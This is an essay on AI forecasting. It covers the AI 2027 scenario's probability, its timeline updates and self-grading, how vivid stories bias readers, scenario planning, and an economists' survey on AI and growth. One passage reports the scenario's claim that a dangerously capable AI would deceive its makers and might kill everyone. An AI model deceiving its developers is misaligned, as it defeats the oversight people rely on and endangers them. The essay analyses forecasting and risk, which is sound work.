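Kokotajlo and colleagues call *AI 2027* their "best guess" and say they aimed for predictive accuracy, but they also call it one of many possible futures. They give no probability for the whole scenario, and any sensible figure would be very small. If a scenario contains 20 events and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all 20 happen is about 1%. That scenario can still be more likely than any other with as much detail.

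The date in the title caused more confusion. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with smaller chances in every later year. The most likely year is 2027 and the median is 2029, but there is a 75% chance that AGI arrives after 2027. The title gives only the most likely year, but a legislature choosing between a safeguard that takes one year to build and one that takes three needs the probability for each year.

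Readers had some reason to take *AI 2027* seriously. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who led the project, had written a similar scenario in 2021 that covered the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* credits him with getting nearly everything right, with exceptions such as US limits on chip exports to China, which he predicted for mid-2024 but which came in late 2022. However, Scott Alexander, who wrote that assessment, also co-wrote *AI 2027*.

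### How the forecasts moved

The forecasting company FutureSearch worked on the project's timelines but disagreed with them from the start, expecting "superhuman coders" to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did (FutureSearch, 2025). A superhuman coder can do any programming task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. *AI 2027 Update* (FutureSearch, 2026) shows three of the other forecasters moving towards FutureSearch's later date during 2025. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland then moved most of the way back in early 2026.

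At their most cautious, Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. Some of the press treated this as a retreat. Kokotajlo replied that the group's timelines had already been longer than 2027 when the story came out and were now "a bit longer still".

A forecaster who changes a date in response to evidence is doing the job properly, but swings of several years within a few months suggest that the evidence is thin. The summer 2026 forecasts, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) describe in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, show how much depends on a few uncertain inputs. They concern an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the simplest version of the model, "uplift" is the factor by which AI speeds up programming,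 and uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2 today, expects uplift minus 1 to double every five months, and thinks an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 / 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

If today's uplift is only 1.2, the top of the range METR found in a study of programmers, the same calculation gives 33 months. METR thought its figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In a survey, Anthropic employees estimated an uplift of about 4, but they may well have exaggerated.

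Kokotajlo found it striking that two other methods, based on company revenue and on the length of the tasks AI can finish, gave almost the same date. This agreement should add some confidence, though less than three independent forecasts would, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

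### Comparing the story with events

AI 2027 is detailed enough to be easy to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measures such as benchmark scores had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule. With more data, they raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026, and the summer update gives a range of 70% to 90%. At 75% of the predicted pace, events that the scenario fits into a year would take 16 months.

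The authors think the early 2026 section of AI 2027, "Coding Automation", held up very well, as did the claim that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones. They think the mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", did not. In that section, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritises acquiring chips, but the authors have seen no sign of either. This matters for the rest of the plot because fear of the Chinese project drives many of OpenBrain's later decisions. AI 2027 also overestimated how prominent AI would become in public opinion, at least on the survey the authors had chosen as the measure, and how much AI was already speeding up research when the story began.

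The authors graded their own predictions, and the overall score depends partly on how they averaged the grades. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the February figure from 65% to 75%. Even so, *AI 2027* has done well for a forecast with so many specific, dated predictions.

The scenario's success so far is mostly evidence about P(X), the chance that AI reaches a dangerous level soon. The claim that such an AI would deceive its makers and might kill everyone is about P(H|X), and nobody can test that claim until AI reaches that level. Readers impressed by the early chapters should become more confident in the scenario's dates, but only slightly more so in either ending.

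The summer update also changed what the group forecasts. Its dates now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down. Brendan Halstead, for instance, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 on that assumption. Suppose that a slowdown is 30% likely and would cut the chance to 20%. The overall chance is then

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

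The paper describes the conditional figure as more informative than one that allows for slowdowns. This is true for a government deciding whether to impose a slowdown, because the government controls whether the condition is met. But a university deciding how many programmers to train needs the 48% figure, and has to supply its own estimate of the chance of a slowdown.

### What vivid detail does to a reader

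Alexander contributed to *AI 2027* mainly by rewriting the others' text in a more engaging style. Vivid detail can make an event seem more likely, as it did with the Californian dam and the break-up of Canada.

At a conference in 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second event is a special case of the first, yet the forecasters gave it an average probability of 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, and the forecasters seem to have judged how coherent the story was.

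Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then judged its imagined result to be more likely than the other group did.

Trying to imagine an outcome can also make it seem less likely if it is hard to picture. In a 1985 experiment by Steven Sherman and colleagues, students who imagined catching a disease with concrete symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who tried to imagine one with symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to.

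Losing control of an AI system is probably hard to picture, more like the inflamed liver than the headache. A story like *AI 2027* might therefore correct readers who had dismissed the danger only because they couldn't picture it, but it might also mislead readers who find the plot convincing. Without a stated probability, readers can't tell whether the story has corrected or misled them. They could write down their own estimate before reading, then ask afterwards which facts in the story justify any change.

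### Scenarios as rehearsal

Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030, which made it harder for any one story to dominate. The scenarios differ in how capable AI is, who controls it and how well countries get along, among other things. In one, AI falls short of expectations. The office intended the scenarios for testing policies and did not assign them probabilities. In a 2026 paper, the OECD set out four paths to 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The paper treats all four as plausible.

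The British scenarios were published just before a summit, which shows who was meant to read them but isn't evidence that they changed any decision. An official could use either set to look for scenarios in which a policy fails, as analysts do with climate futures in robust decision making. If a plan to retrain office workers succeeds when AI progress slows but fails when it accelerates, that is useful to know even without the probability of either scenario.

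Organisations also use scenarios to practise. The oil company Shell made the method famous in the early 1970s, when its planners took managers through a future in which oil producers restricted supply. The planners later credited the exercise with helping Shell respond to the 1973 oil shock. They were not neutral judges, and nobody knows how Shell would have done without the exercise. But the reasoning is sound, because people who have rehearsed a crisis have found some of the gaps in their plans and may recognise its first signs sooner.

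*AI 2027* grew partly out of more than a dozen role-playing exercises with hundreds of people. A health ministry that plays through an AI-assisted epidemic in this way might discover that nobody has the authority to order a model offline on a weekend. It can fix that without knowing whether the epidemic is 1% or 20% likely, and the fix would help in other emergencies too.

It is nearly true that planners can rehearse for a crisis without knowing its probability, because rehearsals are cheap. If an exercise costs 0.1 units and would save 10 units in the crisis it prepares for, it is worthwhile whenever the crisis is more than 1% likely, so the ministry needs to know only that the probability isn't tiny. It needs better estimates if it has to choose three exercises from a list of 30 possible crises, or if the exercise ends with a request for a new laboratory. By then, participants may overestimate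 the probability of an epidemic because they have just spent a day imagining one.

### Economists put odds on three scenarios

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) attached probabilities to scenarios and to their consequences. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Every respondent considered three scenarios describing AI in 2030.

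In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that would take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people do. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

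The economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average, and the other groups gave it between 13% and 18%. The table shows the median economist's forecasts for the United States. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The "weighted average" column weights the three conditional forecasts by the average probability the economists gave each scenario.

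| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | Stated overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the scenario | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | | |
| Annual growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Annual growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Participation, 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| Participation, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 57.6% | 58.3% |

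The last two columns agree closely for growth and for participation in 2030. For 2050, the stated participation rate is 0.7 percentage points too high. This may not be any respondent's mistake, because the figures are group medians, like those in the epidemic survey. Karger and colleagues also checked each person's answers and asked people to reconsider any that were inconsistent.

Economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, though their overall forecasts alone might suggest that they expect AI to stall. They doubted that even very capable AI would change the economy quickly, often pointing out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Growth of 3.5% would still be below the US average of about 4% from 1951 to 1973.

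The conditional forecasts don't isolate the effect of AI. Forecast labor force participation in 2050 is 4.2 percentage points lower under rapid progress than under slow progress. That is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round down to 10 million. They caution that a world with rapid progress may also differ in other ways, so a government that slowed AI might save fewer jobs than this difference suggests.

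For some policies, the probability of each scenario hardly matters. The median economist expected a retraining programme for displaced workers to raise labour force participation in 2030 by half a percentage point overall, and by a full point if AI progress is rapid. Since the programme is expected to help in both cases, it makes sense that 72% of economists supported it when no scenario was specified.

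### Why the scenarios explain so little of the uncertainty

Karger and colleagues also asked how much of the uncertainty about growth comes from not knowing which scenario will happen. They measured uncertainty as variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one. If rapid progress has probability p and raises expected growth by d percentage points, then

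variance between scenarios = p × (1 − p) × d²

For growth in 2025–2029, d is about 1, so the variance between scenarios is about 0.14 × 0.86 × 1² = 0.12, out of a total variance of about 2.2. The exact share between scenarios is 5.1%, and the other 94.9% is within them.

This is mainly because the forecasts within each scenario are so spread out, rather than because the odds of rapid progress are low. Even if rapid progress had a 50% chance, the share would rise only to about 8%. Learning that progress would be rapid would make the economists less certain about growth, increasing the standard deviation from 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points.

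By the same method, the economists' disagreements about growth within a scenario account for 16.1% of the variance, while their disagreements about the odds of the scenarios account for only 0.3%. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that people disagree about AI's effect on growth mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. On these figures, most of the economists' disagreement about growth would remain even if they agreed on how fast AI will improve.

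But the scenarios may be too broad to prove this. The "rapid" scenario covers everything from an AI that barely surpasses people to one that leaves them far behind. If one economist pictures the first and another the second, their disagreement about AI will look like a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues accept that this could happen, but think the effect was small because the written explanations mostly described similar worlds, with faster progress in mental tasks than in robotics.

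### Whether 14% still looks right

The survey's odds were probably too low by the end of 2026. In February, a separate panel answered the same question, and its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the original survey. The panels had different members, so the gap may not mean that economists changed their minds.

Later results point the same way. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts for METR's time-horizon test, which measures the length of programming tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. In April and May, the median expert predicted that the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. Leading models now often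 finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the slow scenario for 2030 looks much like the present, at least for programming.

The best reason not to raise the odds of rapid progress much further is that it requires robots that can work in any home or factory as cheaply and reliably as people do. A model that excels at programming is only weak evidence that such robots will exist by 2030. The survey also asked which scenario a panel of experts would consider the best overall match. If AI is superhuman at computer work but still clumsy at physical tasks, the experts might well choose "moderate".

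How much the error matters depends on the decision. Suppose the right odds are 10% for slow progress, 40% for moderate and 50% for rapid. If the economists' conditional forecasts stay the same, expected growth for 2025–2029 rises only from 2.5% to 2.9%. Expected participation in 2050 falls by about 1.4 percentage points, or 3.6 million people at today's population. A finance ministry would notice these changes but probably wouldn't need to rewrite its plans.

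Forecasts of catastrophe depend much more on the odds of rapid AI progress than growth forecasts do. In a mid-2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance that AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if progress to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. If rapid progress is 14% likely, that scenario contributes 0.7 percentage points to the overall risk, and if it is 50% likely, it contributes 2.5 points. A government that took its odds from the economists' survey might get its growth forecast nearly right and still spend far too little on preventing a disaster.
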